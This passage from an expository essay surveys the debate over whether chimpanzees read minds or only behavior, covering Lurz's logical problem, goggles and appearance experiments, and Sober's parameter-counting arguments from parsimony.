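| Mindreader that infers knowledge from the broad category | Through the category, then through "knows where the food is" | 7 |

Whiten compares an animal that uses separate behavior rules with a mindreader that doesn't need them, and finds that the mindreader needs three fewer links. Povinelli and Vonk start with a behavior-reader and add mindreading to everything it already has. This adds one link if the behavior-reader has a broad category and six if it has separate rules. Both calculations are correct, but they make different assumptions about whether a mindreader also needs the behavior rules.

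Fitzpatrick describes the disagreement as between two kinds of simplicity. Tomasello and Call want what he calls psychological unity, in which a single concept explains the chimpanzees' responses in all the experiments. Povinelli and Vonk judge simplicity by how much the animal has to represent. He adds that there are other kinds of simplicity. Comparative psychologists have traditionally preferred the least sophisticated process that fits the data, which favors behavior-reading, while a preference for explaining similar behavior in similar ways favors mindreading. Nobody has a principled way to weigh these kinds of simplicity against each other.

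Fitzpatrick concludes that a theory's simplicity is not in itself a reason to believe it. When a simpler theory is more plausible, it is because of something we already know about the case. He calls this the deflationary account of simplicity. If he is right, Povinelli and Vonk's reply that mindreading involves more representation is "beside the point."

### Could chimpanzees have learned the rules?

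Fitzpatrick thinks the problem with a long list of rules is that the chimpanzees may have had no opportunity to learn them. He compares this to Noam Chomsky's argument that children know more about their language than they could have learned from what they hear, so some of that knowledge must come from the children themselves. For chimpanzees, the extra knowledge would come from a concept of seeing.

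He complains that Povinelli and Vonk's mindreader is too limited, because she records how cues and behavior go together and then attaches a mental state that adds nothing to the prediction. In the main theories of mindreading, a concept of seeing could let the subordinate predict correctly what the dominant will do near a transparent barrier without ever having watched another chimpanzee near one. She might have a rough theory of what blocks a view, and infer from it that the dominant can see food through the barrier. Or she might simulate, noticing that she herself can see through the barrier and asking what she would do in the dominant's place. The 2004 concession about novel situations comes very close to this. The remaining dispute is whether chimpanzees have passed a test that was novel enough.

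The transparent barrier is a weaker example than Fitzpatrick suggests, because the subordinates in that test only stopped preferring the food behind the barrier. A behavior-reader who had learned only that rivals leave food behind opaque objects would have no rule for a transparent one. She would have no reason to prefer either piece, and so would behave just like a mindreader. The result does count against a behavior-reader who had learned that rivals leave food behind any solid object, since she would still prefer the food behind the barrier.

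Rocks and tree trunks are both solid and opaque, so it is unclear why a chimpanzee would learn the narrower rule. But food in front of a transparent barrier may look to her like food in the open.

The tunnel experiment by Melis and colleagues is a better example because the chimpanzees did show a preference. Melis and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that the animals had ever stolen food from a competitor whom they could only partly see and could not monitor during the theft. Fitzpatrick asks whether there is good evidence for this, and whether the chimpanzees might have generalized from other occasions when they approached food under cover.

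In another condition, Melis and colleagues rewarded the chimpanzees for responding to an arbitrary cue. The experimenters arranged for the cue to affect what the person did, but it had nothing to do with the person's mental states. The chimpanzees did not learn to use it. Fitzpatrick doesn't regard this as conclusive, but says that anyone who explains the other results by learned rules should explain why chimpanzees learn some rules so easily and fail to learn others.

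Povinelli and Henley (2020) criticized this style of argument in an article on tool use. They wrote that to show higher-order reasoning, researchers need a task similar enough to the animal's past experience for it to make sense of the problem, but different enough that past experience cannot solve it. They called this balance unprincipled. The tunnel experiment is open to the same criticism. The chimpanzees had to recognize the setup as a chance to steal food from a rival, and nobody has measured how much else they could have carried over from earlier thefts.

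### Innate rules and one broad concept

The skeptic could instead say that the rules are innate, which would explain why the chimpanzees missed the arbitrary cue. They might have evolved to notice faces and barriers but not whatever signal an experimenter invents.

Ancestral primates probably seldom met transparent barriers, which is a good objection to an innate rule about those barriers in particular. It is a weaker objection to a more general ability that evolved for ordinary surroundings and happens to work in new ones. A plausible candidate is the ability to track *line of gaze*, the straight line from another animal's eyes to the first food or opaque object it reaches. A chimpanzee that could track such lines among rocks and bushes could also do so the first time it met a transparent barrier.

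Line of gaze is also the best candidate for a single behavioral concept covering all the experiments. An opaque barrier, unlike a transparent one, interrupts the line from the dominant to the food. Joe had a line of gaze to the food when the experimenter hid it, and Mary did not. The opaque tunnel interrupts the line from the person in the booth to the chimpanzee's arm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Penn and Povinelli admitted in 2007 that tracking lines of gaze across all the control conditions is cognitively sophisticated, but insisted that it is still behavior-reading. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has argued that computations this complex would be as demanding as theory of mind.

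Fitzpatrick doubts that any behavioral concept can play this role. It would have to be broad enough to explain the animals' flexibility, narrow enough that a chimpanzee could plausibly acquire it, and not really a mental concept. He suspects that even "transparent" and "opaque" make no sense without some notion of visibility. But a chimpanzee can tell whether things show through a surface just by looking, without thinking about what anyone else can see, so line of gaze need not be a mental concept.

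It is harder to explain how a chimpanzee with no concept of seeing finds out what a line of gaze predicts. She would have to learn or inherit separate expectations that rivals go for food at the end of such a line, that an earlier line still matters after the door has closed, and that a line to her own arm means trouble. A mindreader could get all of these from her own experience of seeing things and acting on what she saw. A broad behavioral concept therefore simplifies the cues but leaves several separate predictions to explain. Experiments that require several predictions from the same cue, as Whiten recommended, would test this directly.

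The skeptics' position also has some tension in it. Povinelli and Vonk suggested that evolution may have given chimpanzees "highly-focused behavioral representations" for competing over food. Such narrow representations are easy to evolve, but they do not explain success in unfamiliar situations. A broad concept would, but a chimpanzee using one is doing something much closer to what Whiten described.

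Fitzpatrick suggests looking for the mistakes that a chimpanzee with narrow rules would make. Experimenters could put a frame around a transparent barrier, or change its color or size without making it harder to see through, and check whether the animals' choices change. He cites research by the psychologist Renée Baillargeon, who found that infants fail to extend what they know about hidden objects to similar cases. If chimpanzees made errors like these, they would probably be relying on narrow rules. If they made none, they might be mindreaders, but they might also be tracking lines of gaze, which a frame doesn't block.

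## Lurz's logical problem and the experiments designed to solve it

A chimpanzee that tracked lines of gaze would behave like a mindreader in most of the food competition experiments. In a 2009 article and in his book *Mindreading Animals* (2011), the philosopher Robert Lurz argued that such experiments face a *logical problem*, because every mindreading hypothesis has a behavior-reading counterpart that relies on the same cues and predicts the same results.

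Others had noticed the difficulty long before Lurz. Kristin Andrews, who reviewed his book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds versions of it in comments by the philosophers Gilbert Harman, Daniel Dennett and Jonathan Bennett on Premack and Woodruff's 1978 article. She also connects it with the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, who saw no need to posit a mental state if stimuli alone could predict the behavior. Andrews credits Lurz with the name, but Roche, in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, lists an earlier use by Hurley and Nudds in 2006.

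### Building the behavior-reading twin

Lurz starts from a point that Whiten, Povinelli and Vonk all accept, that an animal can learn about another's mental states only from its behavior and surroundings. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, sets out the recipe by which Lurz turns this into an objection. Here it is for the first food competition experiment, in which a subordinate chimpanzee could take food hidden from a dominant by an opaque barrier:

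1. State the mindreading hypothesis. The subordinate thinks that the dominant does not see the food, and she expects animals that do not see food to leave it alone.
2. Find the observable facts that would tell her this. The barrier leaves the dominant with no *direct line of gaze* to the food.
3. Put those facts in place of the mental state. The subordinate notices that the dominant has no direct line of gaze to the food, and she expects animals without one to leave the food alone.

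The hypothesis in the third step, which Lurz calls the *complementary* behavior-reading hypothesis, is the counterpart of the mindreading hypothesis in the first. On both hypotheses the subordinate uses the same cues and expects the same behavior, so her choice cannot favor one over the other. Counting links can't distinguish them either, because "sees" and "has a direct line of gaze" would have the same links.

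However, the second step of the recipe involves an unstated choice. An animal can tell from any of several facts that a rival knows where the food is. If the twin uses these facts separately, it loses the economy of Whiten's variable. If it groups them in one category, somebody has to say which observable feature they share. Line of gaze is an obvious answer for seeing, but the answer for knowing and believing is less obvious.

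### Why more controls don't remove the twin

The logical problem is easy to confuse with a weaker complaint, that a skeptic can always invent a behavior rule after seeing the results. For example, the skeptic might say that the subordinate just likes food near barriers or reacts to the dominant's posture. Lurz calls an explanation like this a *minimal* behavior-reading hypothesis if it leaves out some of the cues that the mindreading hypothesis uses. Experimenters can deal with these hypotheses one at a time, as they did when they used a transparent barrier to test whether the subordinate just liked barriers. According to Roche, Lurz thinks that no experiment could control for every plausible explanation of this kind, but he doesn't think one has to.

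The twin hypothesis is different because anyone can state it before the experiment starts. A control that changes what the dominant chimpanzee can see usually changes her line of gaze too, so it doesn't rule out the twin. Tomasello and Call can't object that the explanation is patchy either, because the twin uses a single concept wherever the mindreading hypothesis does. Only an experiment in which the two hypotheses predict different behavior can distinguish them.

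There are two main proposals for such an experiment. One gives the animal private experience of an object whose effect on others it has never observed. The other uses objects that change how food looks without blocking anyone's line of gaze.

### The goggles test

Heyes proposed the first kind of experiment in 1998. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that differ on the outside only in the color of their rims. She can see through one pair but not the other. Two people then put on one pair each, and she can beg for food from either person. She has never watched anyone else wear the goggles, so she has had no chance to learn how people behave in either pair. If she begs from the person who can see, she must be drawing on what happened when she wore the goggles herself. Povinelli and Vonk's test with colored buckets has the same design.

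Lurz did not accept this as a solution. A chimpanzee that wears the goggles might learn only that one pair blocks a line of gaze and the other doesn't. It could then apply what it already expects of individuals whose line of gaze is blocked. Roche reports that Lurz considers the logical problem insoluble for simple seeing, meaning seeing an object as opposed to seeing it *as* something.

The test still rules out less capable behavior-readers, and several groups have tried it. Vonk and Povinelli published a version with buckets in 2011, and the chimpanzees failed. *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) reports two versions tried at a sanctuary in Uganda.

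The first tested whether chimpanzees follow a person's gaze. Each of 25 chimpanzees spent eight minutes with a mask shaped like a hand mirror, which an experimenter held between the animal's eyes and some toys or fruit. On one day the mask was opaque, and on another it had a fly screen the animal could see through. The experimenter then held a mask in front of her own face and turned toward a toy at one side. Eighteen-month-old infants had passed a similar test with blindfolds, following a blindfolded adult's gaze more often if they had been able to see through the blindfold themselves. The chimpanzees looked where the experimenter was facing in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced (P = 0.913).

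The second version let chimpanzees steal food from a person, as in the tunnel experiment by Melis and colleagues. Each of two boxes held a piece of banana. One box had an opaque lid and the other a lid made of fly screen. When the screen lid was propped open, the chimpanzee could see through it. Once it was closed, it looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the experimenter could still see through it from hers. If the experimenter saw a hand reaching in, she pulled the food away. In a second condition, a transparent lid replaced the screen. In a control, one lid was opaque and the other transparent, but the experimenter left the room.

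Eighteen chimpanzees completed 24 trials of each condition. When the other lid was a screen, they chose the box with the opaque lid in about 56% of trials, more often than chance (P = 0.036). They did no better when the other lid was transparent, and they had no preference in the control. They did not improve between the first and second sessions, which counts against learning during the test.

The effect is small. A chimpanzee choosing at random would pick the opaque lid in an average of 12 out of 24 trials, and these animals averaged between 13 and 14. No individual scored significantly above chance in both conditions. The comparison with the control looks stronger (P = 0.01), but the standard error Karg and colleagues report matches one calculated by treating all 432 choices in each condition as independent. They aren't independent, because only 18 animals made them, and an animal that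 favors one side or color will do so repeatedly. The test against chance is more trustworthy because it uses one score per animal.

*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) combined the goggles test with a test of false belief in 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape spent about five minutes near a white cloth barrier. For about half of them the cloth was opaque, and for the others it was a mesh they could see through from close up. The two barriers looked identical from a distance.

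The apes later watched a video while a device tracked their eyes. A man watched an ape-like character hide an object in one of two boxes, then went behind the barrier. The character moved the object to the other box, then took it out and left with it. The man came back and reached toward a point between the boxes for six seconds. An ape that thought he had seen nothing from behind the barrier should expect him to search the first box, and might look there in advance, but an ape that thought he had watched everything should not expect this.

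Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during those six seconds. The 13 that had experienced the barrier as opaque spent more of that time looking at the first box than at the second (P = 0.019), while the 17 that had seen through it showed no bias (P = 0.42). The difference between the groups was significant (P = 0.033), but their first looks did not differ (P = 0.46).

That result needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it. Kano and colleagues modeled their experiment on human studies whose replications had mostly succeeded with one version of the story and failed with another. They chose the version that had failed because they considered it the more stringent test. Their success agrees with their earlier results in apes, but the failed human replications leave some doubt about what this kind of looking measures. Results from other species are mixed. The ravens in the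 peephole experiment extended their own experience to an unseen rival, but *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result for dogs.

### Barriers that change how food looks

Lurz's own proposal does not rely on simple seeing. He suggests that mindreading may have evolved to help animals predict others' behavior when appearances mislead. In such cases, a mindreader could work out that a rival will act on how things *look* to him. The rival's line of gaze depends only on where things are, so it contains no information about how they look to him.

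In his best-known design, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee both learn that yellow bananas are real and orange ones are fake. The subordinate alone then learns that red transparent barriers make yellow objects look orange, while clear ones leave colors unchanged. She learns this by using the barriers with toys, never with bananas. In the version Andrews describes in her review, the two animals then compete over two yellow bananas, one behind a clear barrier and one behind a red barrier. The dominant has a direct line of gaze to both. A mindreading subordinate should take the banana behind the red barrier because the dominant will think it is fake.

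As Colin Allen explains in American Scientist (2012), Lurz claims only that a success would separate this particular mindreading hypothesis from its behavior-reading counterpart, not that it would eliminate every behavior-reading explanation. Buckner and Andrews both doubt even the narrower claim. Andrews suggests that the subordinate might treat the red barrier as a strange obstacle that interferes with a line of gaze, and so expect the dominant to go for the other banana.

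In a more thorough objection, Buckner argues that Lurz did not fully follow his own recipe, because line of gaze is only part of the evidence for how something looks to another animal. The colors of the barrier and the object behind it are also observable. A subordinate could class a direct line of gaze to an orange object together with a line of gaze through a red barrier to a yellow one. She has already learned that dominants ignore orange bananas, so she can expect them to ignore anything else in that class.

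| What the subordinate tracks | What she expects the dominant to do | Safer banana |
|---|---|---|
| How each banana looks to the dominant | Take the one behind the clear barrier | Behind the red barrier |
| Direct line of gaze alone | Take either | Neither |
| Line of gaze, barrier color and object color | Take the one behind the clear barrier | Behind the red barrier |

The first and third rows predict the same choice, so the logical problem returns. But the third subordinate is sophisticated. A yellow banana behind red plastic and an orange banana in the open have little in common physically, so the obvious way for her to group them is to notice that they look alike *to her*.

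Roche raises a related objection using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has never heard of the illusion will probably say that the lines are unequal. Another person could predict this answer from how the lines look to him and the rule that people say what fits that appearance, without attributing any mental state to the first person. A chimpanzee could do the same with the bananas. The objection matters especially for Lurz because his theory holds that animals could notice how things appear to them before they could attribute appearances to others.

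In 2011 Lurz and the psychologist Carla Krachun proposed a similar test using grapes in containers that make them look larger or smaller than they are. The chimpanzee has to anticipate which grape will look larger to a human competitor.

In *Differing views*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment similar to these proposals. They fixed two edible sticks of equal length to the subject's side of an upright board. One stuck out further beyond the edge, so it looked longer to a competitor on the far side. The competitor chose a stick in private, and the subject then chose without knowing which one was gone. A subject who understood how the sticks looked from the other side should avoid the one that looked longer to the competitor.

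At first the 16 chimpanzees appeared to succeed, choosing the longer-looking stick less often after a competitor had chosen than when they played alone (P = 0.007). But when they played alone they preferred that stick, even though they could see that the two were equal. They might have expected the competitor to share their preference, without considering how the sticks looked to her. Karg and colleagues ran a follow-up in which the chimpanzees had no preference when alone. With a competitor they chose at random, and Karg and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees had attributed their own preference to the competitor in the original experiment. Six-year-old children did better, but only those who played against a competitor first. They took the shorter-looking stick in 75% of trials, compared with 43% when they played alone.

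The chimpanzees may have failed partly because they could not stop themselves from reaching for where the longer stick had been. During training, they could see through the board that one stick was longer, and the competitor always took that one, yet they still chose its empty place in 60% of trials. An animal with this problem will do badly at the game even if it understands appearances.

In a 2018 study with chimpanzees, Lurz and colleagues used mirrors, which let a person see something without facing it. Kano and colleagues cite the study as evidence that chimpanzees do not rely on line of gaze alone, although a skeptic could reply that a line of gaze may bend at a mirror. In *Do Chimpanzees Predict Others' Behavior by Simulating Their Beliefs?*, Lurz, Krachun and colleagues (2022) investigated whether chimpanzees simulate others' beliefs, which they regard as simpler than representing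 them as beliefs. If apes predict behavior by simulation, passing these tests might show neither that they read behavior using learned rules nor that they attribute mental states.

### What an animal learns from its own experience

The goggles test assumes that a chimpanzee learns a fact about minds from her own experience and applies it to others. Andrews questioned this in 2005. A chimpanzee with an opaque bucket on her head may find that she bumps into things and can't pick up what she wants. She could conclude that anyone wearing that bucket *can't do things*, and beg from the person not wearing it because only someone who can do things will hand over food. Andrews compares this to falling ill after eating a poisonous berry alone, then predicting that the berry will make others sick without thinking about their minds.

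Vonk replied, in correspondence with Andrews, that the bucket doesn't restrict the chimpanzees' movements, so they would have no reason to learn anything about what they can't do. Andrews answered that a chimpanzee who could do everything while wearing the opaque bucket would have no reason to think someone else wearing it couldn't give her food. This answer is less convincing than the original objection, because the chimpanzee might have learned the connection between seeing and giving food before she encountered the bucket.

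Andrews's objection is also weaker against the later experiments. The chimpanzees in the stealing experiment only watched peanuts through the screen. They never wore it, and it didn't hamper them. The apes in Kano's study likewise sat in front of a cloth while someone moved objects behind it.

A different objection does apply to those experiments. An animal may learn something about the *object*, for instance that people can see through a particular lid, and use it to decide whether a rival has a clear line of gaze. *Nonhuman Mindreading*, a set of lecture slides on the logical problem, makes the same objection to Lurz's designs. How an object looks from a given place is a fact about the object and its surroundings, not about any particular mind, so an animal can use that fact without mindreading, as it does when it exploits camouflage.

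Both research teams accept that this explanation is possible. Karg and colleagues reply that the closed screen looked opaque to the chimpanzee at the moment of choice, so she may have had to imagine it from the experimenter's side. Kano and colleagues point out that their two groups of apes watched the same video but expected different things, and no rule about the man's visible actions alone can explain that difference. These are good replies to a skeptic who explains the results with simple rules, but they don't rule out an explanation that predicts the same behavior, in which the animal remembers which barriers let a line of gaze through.

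### Is the problem special to mindreading?

The philosopher Marta Halina argued in 2015 that if no experiment can get rid of the twin, the demand to do so may be unreasonable. She considers the logical problem a version of the *theoretician's dilemma*, a general puzzle about unobservable things in science. If positing electrons lets a physicist get from one set of observations to another, the physicist could apparently connect the observations directly and leave out the electrons. If it doesn't, electrons are no use to the physicist. Electrons seem dispensable either way, yet physicists can have evidence for them without solving this puzzle. Halina thinks comparative psychologists don't have to solve it either.

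She is right that the mere existence of a twin proves little. But the twin in this debate is a rival psychological hypothesis, not just a summary of observations. It says that the chimpanzee has a concept of line of gaze but no concept of seeing. If there is a fact about which concept the chimpanzee has, it is reasonable to ask for evidence of it.

Buckner thinks the trouble with that last step is a problem about what a representation is *about*, and he illustrates it with cows. People recognize cows by their shape, their mooing and the smell of manure. If someone dressed a horse as a cow, played a recording of mooing and added the smell, most people would be fooled. So the human concept of a cow matches those cues more reliably than it matches cows. Yet almost nobody concludes that people think only about cow-like appearances. Any workable theory of representation must allow a concept to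 be about a thing and not only about the evidence for it. Buckner argues that skeptics need to explain why the chimpanzee's concept is only about the evidence when the human concept of a cow isn't.

Several theories of representation explain how an animal can represent a thing itself and not just the cues for it. Buckner favors a revised version of one that Fred Dretske published in 1986. Roughly, Dretske held that a representation is about the thing itself when the animal can detect that thing in several ways and can learn new ones. No fixed list of cues then matches what the representation responds to. By this standard, the goggles tests are informative even if they can't rule out the behavior-reading twin, because they show whether an animal can connect a barrier it has only just encountered to expectations it already had.

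This challenges the skeptic, but it doesn't establish that chimpanzees represent seeing. An animal can detect line of gaze in several ways too, and a chimpanzee could learn new cues for it. A theory on which people think about cows could still imply that chimpanzees have only a concept of line of gaze.

### Strong and weak readings of the variable

Much of this disagreement arises because Whiten's proposal can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, an animal is a mindreader if it has any single state that groups many circumstances of another individual and guides many predictions about that individual. On the strong reading, the state must also represent something specifically mental.

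Skeptics can concede much of the weak reading. Povinelli and Vonk already accept intervening variables. Penn and Povinelli's 2007 concession about lines of gaze grants much of that reading, since a chimpanzee that tracked those lines through all the control conditions would have a unifying variable. But Penn and Povinelli still counted such an animal as a behavior-reader. Bugnyar and colleagues, by contrast, think Whiten's criterion comes closest to one that both sides could use.

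It is harder to say what the strong reading requires. Karg and colleagues quote the psychologist Gergely Csibra, who argued that an animal has a mental concept of seeing only if it understands the result of seeing as a "representational rather than a dispositional state". It must understand that the other individual now has information about the food, not just that she is likely to approach it. Andrews suggests in her review that the contrast may be less clear than it sounds. If mental terms stand for whatever plays a certain causal role, and "direct line of gaze" plays the same role in the chimpanzee's thinking as "seeing" plays in ours, then the two terms refer to the same thing.

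Kano and colleagues discuss an intermediate possibility, Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill's proposal that infants, and perhaps apes, have a *minimal* mindreading system. It keeps track of where another individual last encountered an object, even after someone has moved the object. Such a system would go beyond line of gaze but fall short of the full concept of belief. It could predict where the individual will search, but it should fail when the individual is mistaken about *what* an object is. Experimenters can test this prediction, whereas most disputes about the strong reading don't produce testable predictions.

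Link counting supports the weak reading at best. Success on a goggles test doesn't establish even that, because these tests add a new input and usually measure a single response, whereas Whiten asked for several different predictions from the same state.

Karg and colleagues' 2015 experiments come closest to testing this. All but one of the chimpanzees trained for the stealing experiment had also taken part in the gaze-following experiment, which used masks. If a single variable for what a person can see guided both stealing and gaze-following, the chimpanzees' own experience should have affected both, but it affected only the stealing. Karg and colleagues suggest that gaze-following may be too quick and automatic to reflect what a chimpanzee has worked out about someone's view. The masks and the lids were also different objects, and the animals could use a lid's position as well as its color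 to remember which lid was which. A fairer test would teach the animals about one barrier and then measure both responses to it.

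## Sober's statistical versions of the argument

Both sides of the chimpanzee debate have claimed that their explanation is simpler. Counting links can't show which side is right, because a mindreading hypothesis and its behavior-reading counterpart have the same number of links. Anyone arguing from simplicity has to say what should be counted and why a lower count should matter.

Fitzpatrick shows how hard it is to say what should be counted. He points out that, besides unity, amount of representation and the other kinds of simplicity already described, we could count the cognitive processes an explanation posits, the times each process runs, the rules used in a single piece of reasoning, or the steps in it. These counts can also rank explanations differently.

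Heyes was harsher, and in 1998 she called the arguments from simplicity "procrastination". If the data fit both hypotheses, she thought researchers should suspend judgment and go back to the laboratory: "we need more strong experiments, not more weak arguments." Further experiments did not settle the question either. By 2014 the whole research program seemed to Heyes to be in trouble. Many enthusiasts had become skeptics, and it was no longer clear what the field was trying to find out.

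Elliott Sober shares some of this suspicion, since he doesn't think simplicity is valuable in itself. But he has proposed two statistical arguments that could justify positing something like Whiten's intervening variable. The first is based on the number of adjustable parameters in a model, and the second on a correlation between two things the chimpanzee does.

### Why fewer parameters can help

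In 2009, Sober showed that probability theory makes the simpler hypothesis more probable only in a trivial case. Most people in the debate assume that an animal with second-order states also has first-order ones. If so, "this chimpanzee has second-order states" can't be more probable than "this chimpanzee has first-order states", just as a basket can't be more likely to contain at least two apples than at least one. No evidence could reverse that ranking, so it can't be what skeptics have in mind when they ask for better evidence.

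The relevant comparison is between a chimpanzee that has *only* first-order states and one that has both first-order and second-order states. Probability theory alone doesn't make either more likely, just as it doesn't make a basket more likely to hold exactly one apple than exactly two. Either ranking would require empirical information.

In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, Sober (2018) separates two easily confused uses of parsimony. The "razor of silence" is the principle that we shouldn't assert that something exists if we have no evidence for it. The "razor of denial" is the principle that, in the same situation, we should assert that it doesn't exist. He considers only the first unproblematic. Povinelli and Vonk's claim that behavioral abstractions are enough to explain the data supports only silence about mindreading.

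The statistician Hirotugu Akaike gave a different reason for preferring simple models in the 1970s. An *adjustable parameter* is a number that a model leaves open and that researchers set by fitting the model to data. Adding one never makes the best fit to the existing data worse. But part of what the extra parameter fits is chance, and chance will be different next time. Akaike proved, from fairly general assumptions, that the following score is an unbiased estimate of how well a model fitted to old data will predict new data from the same source:

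score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters

The logarithm is the natural one, and the model with the highest score wins. Sober illustrates the idea with invented figures on lung cancer in four groups of 1,000 people. There are 50 cases among smokers exposed to asbestos, 30 among other smokers, 20 among nonsmokers exposed to asbestos, and 3 among everyone else. Applying the formula to his five models gives these scores, leaving out a constant that is the same for all of them:

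| Model | Adjustable parameters | Log-probability of the data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cause matters | 1 | −478.6 | −479.6 |
| Only asbestos matters | 2 | −471.6 | −473.6 |
| Only smoking matters | 2 | −461.5 | −463.5 |
| Both matter, and their effects add | 3 | −451.8 | −454.8 |
| Both matter, and they interact | 4 | −451.7 | −455.7 |

The last model fits the data perfectly, but it scores worse than the one above it because its extra parameter adds a penalty of one unit and improves the fit by less than a tenth of a unit. The asbestos parameter is much more worthwhile, since adding it to the smoking model improves the fit by almost ten units.

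This score does not depend on what kind of thing a parameter describes. Many comparative psychologists follow a rule of preferring explanations in terms of lower-order states, however many such states an explanation requires. Sober finds no basis for this rule in Akaike's framework.

The score also doesn't depend on the number of causes. If a hundred genes affect an animal's chance of survival, and each helpful variant raises it by the same amount, the model needs only two parameters, a baseline and the size of the increase. So the score isn't a refined way of counting links.

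Sober therefore rewrites the psychologists' rule. Adding second-order states to a model makes it worse if they bring extra parameters and don't improve the fit. But if they let the model drop other parameters and still fit as well, parsimony favors adding them.

### Two parameters against six

Sober applies this to the food competition experiments of Hare and colleagues. His second-order model, Second, has two parameters, *p* and *q*. The subordinate takes the food with probability *p* if she believes the dominant did not see it, and with probability *q* if she believes the dominant did. His first-order model, First, has six parameters, a separate pair for each of three kinds of cue.

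| What the subordinate believes about the situation | Parameter in First | Parameter in Second |
|---|---|---|
| An opaque barrier is between the dominant and the food | p₁ | p |
| No opaque barrier is between them | q₁ | q |
| A transparent barrier is between the dominant and the food | p₂ | q |
| No transparent barrier is between them | q₂ | q |
| The dominant was absent when the food was placed | p₃ | p |
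| The dominant was present when the food was placed | q₃ | q |

First has four more parameters than Second, so it must fit the data better by more than four log units to be preferred. This means the best version of First must make the data more than about 55 times as probable as the best version of Second does.

Sober did not calculate scores for the actual results, and said only that Second might have the better one. This would depend on how much subordinates' behavior differs between situations that Second treats alike. In an invented example with 100 trials in each of the six situations, subordinates take the food in 40 trials of each situation where the dominant has seen it, in 75 when there is an opaque barrier, and in 85 when the dominant was absent. Second has to use a single value, 80%, for the last two situations. First can match each exactly, but this improves its fit by only about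 1.6 units, so Second scores better. If the counts are 70 and 90 instead, the improvement is about 6.5 units and First scores better.

The amount of data matters too. With 1,000 trials in each situation and the original rates of 75% and 85%, First gains about 16 units and clearly does better than Second. So Second is likely to do best when there is little data, as is usual in this field.

First could also outperform Second for reasons unrelated to mindreading. The subordinate had two pieces of food available in the barrier experiments, but mostly one in the experiments on what the dominant had seen earlier. Even a subordinate who understood exactly what the dominant knew might take food at different rates in the two setups. Second, as Sober wrote it, doesn't account for this difference. Sober isn't committed to these particular models, and a defender of mindreading could add a parameter for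 the setup, but then the difference in parsimony would shrink.

Pooling the animals adds a further complication. Sober discusses an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which chimpanzees could give food to another chimpanzee with no loss to themselves. The pooled results suggested complete indifference, yet two of the six animals showed possible signs of altruism. Sober doesn't see this as a paradox, because the model that best predicts the group's next results may not be the one that best predicts each animal's. Similarly, in the mindreading experiments, Second could have the best score for the pooled subordinates even if some of them were following separate rules.

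### When the situation fixes the belief

All these parameters are probabilities of an action given a *belief*, but experimenters can observe only how often the action follows a *situation*. To connect the two, Sober makes two assumptions. The first is that the belief *screens off* the situation from the action, meaning that once we know what the subordinate believes, the situation gives no further information about what she will do. The second is that the situation always produces the belief. If the dominant was absent, the subordinate believes with probability 1 that the dominant did not see the food.

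The second assumption makes it possible to apply the score. Suppose subordinates take the food in 80% of the trials in which the dominant was absent. They might always believe that she did not see it and act on this belief 80% of the time. Or they might form the belief in only 75% of trials, always take the food when they have it, and take it 20% of the time when they don't, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. The data can't distinguish these possibilities, so there is no unique best estimate. If the belief always forms, the probability that they take the food when they have it must be 80%. Sober says there may be another way around the problem, but he doesn't see what it would be.

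He then uses the assumption to answer Povinelli and Vonk, who would say that a proper model of a mindreader must include both kinds of belief. In such a model, which Sober calls First+Second, each situation produces a first-order belief, each first-order belief leads to the second-order one, and the second-order belief guides the action. But if every step before the action happens with certainty, the only parameters left are *p* and *q*. First+Second therefore has no more parameters than Second, and four fewer than First.

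Sober concedes that this may seem strange, but replies that refusing to compare First with Second would rule out in advance that second-order states could ever simplify a model. He has a point, since a behaviorist could use the same objection to insist that adding beliefs and desires to a psychological theory never simplifies it, because the animal would still need all its reflexes.

But the extra layer in First+Second avoids adding adjustable parameters only because Sober assumed that it never fails. If a subordinate sometimes overlooked the dominant's absence, or noticed it and drew no conclusion, a full model would need parameters for those failures. Povinelli and Vonk were also talking about how much goes on in the chimpanzee's head, which the score isn't meant to measure. A theory with few adjustable parameters can describe an elaborate mechanism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's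 entry on Ockham's razor uses this debate to make the point that one theory may be simpler because it unifies two sets of observations, while its rival is simpler because each of the separate processes it posits is less complex than the unifying one.

Sober departed from the 2009 count in his book *Ockham's Razors* (2015). There he treated mindreading as the hypothesis with an extra adjustable parameter, and so as less parsimonious but more unified.

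A more serious limitation of the 2009 comparison is that it cannot distinguish Second from a behavior-reading model that uses one broad category in place of three cues. In this model, the behavior-reader considers only whether the dominant has had a line of gaze to the food in its present place. The answer is no when there is an opaque barrier and when the dominant was absent, and yes in the other four situations. Like Second, the model has two parameters, one for each answer, and it groups the situations in the same way. The two models therefore assign the same probability to any given set of results and always get the same score.

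Sober's first argument is therefore a good reason to prefer one variable to many when the data support that choice, but it can't show that the variable is mental. Clatterbuck (2015), in *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models*, likewise argues that Sober's approach does not adequately answer the logical problem.

A winning score also isn't evidence that the posited belief exists, because the score estimates predictive accuracy, and a model known to be false can sometimes be expected to predict better than a true one. Sober accepts treating models as instruments for prediction, but he adds that this doesn't make the things they refer to fictional. For example, someone can regard all five lung cancer models as idealizations and still believe that asbestos exists.

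### Two responses with one cause

Sober's other argument developed from his 1998 paper on when to posit an intervening variable. In that paper, he applied his test to chimpanzees and to a conditioning experiment in which a learned response generalized to other responses. In chapter 4 of the 2015 book, he designed a new experiment for chimpanzees.

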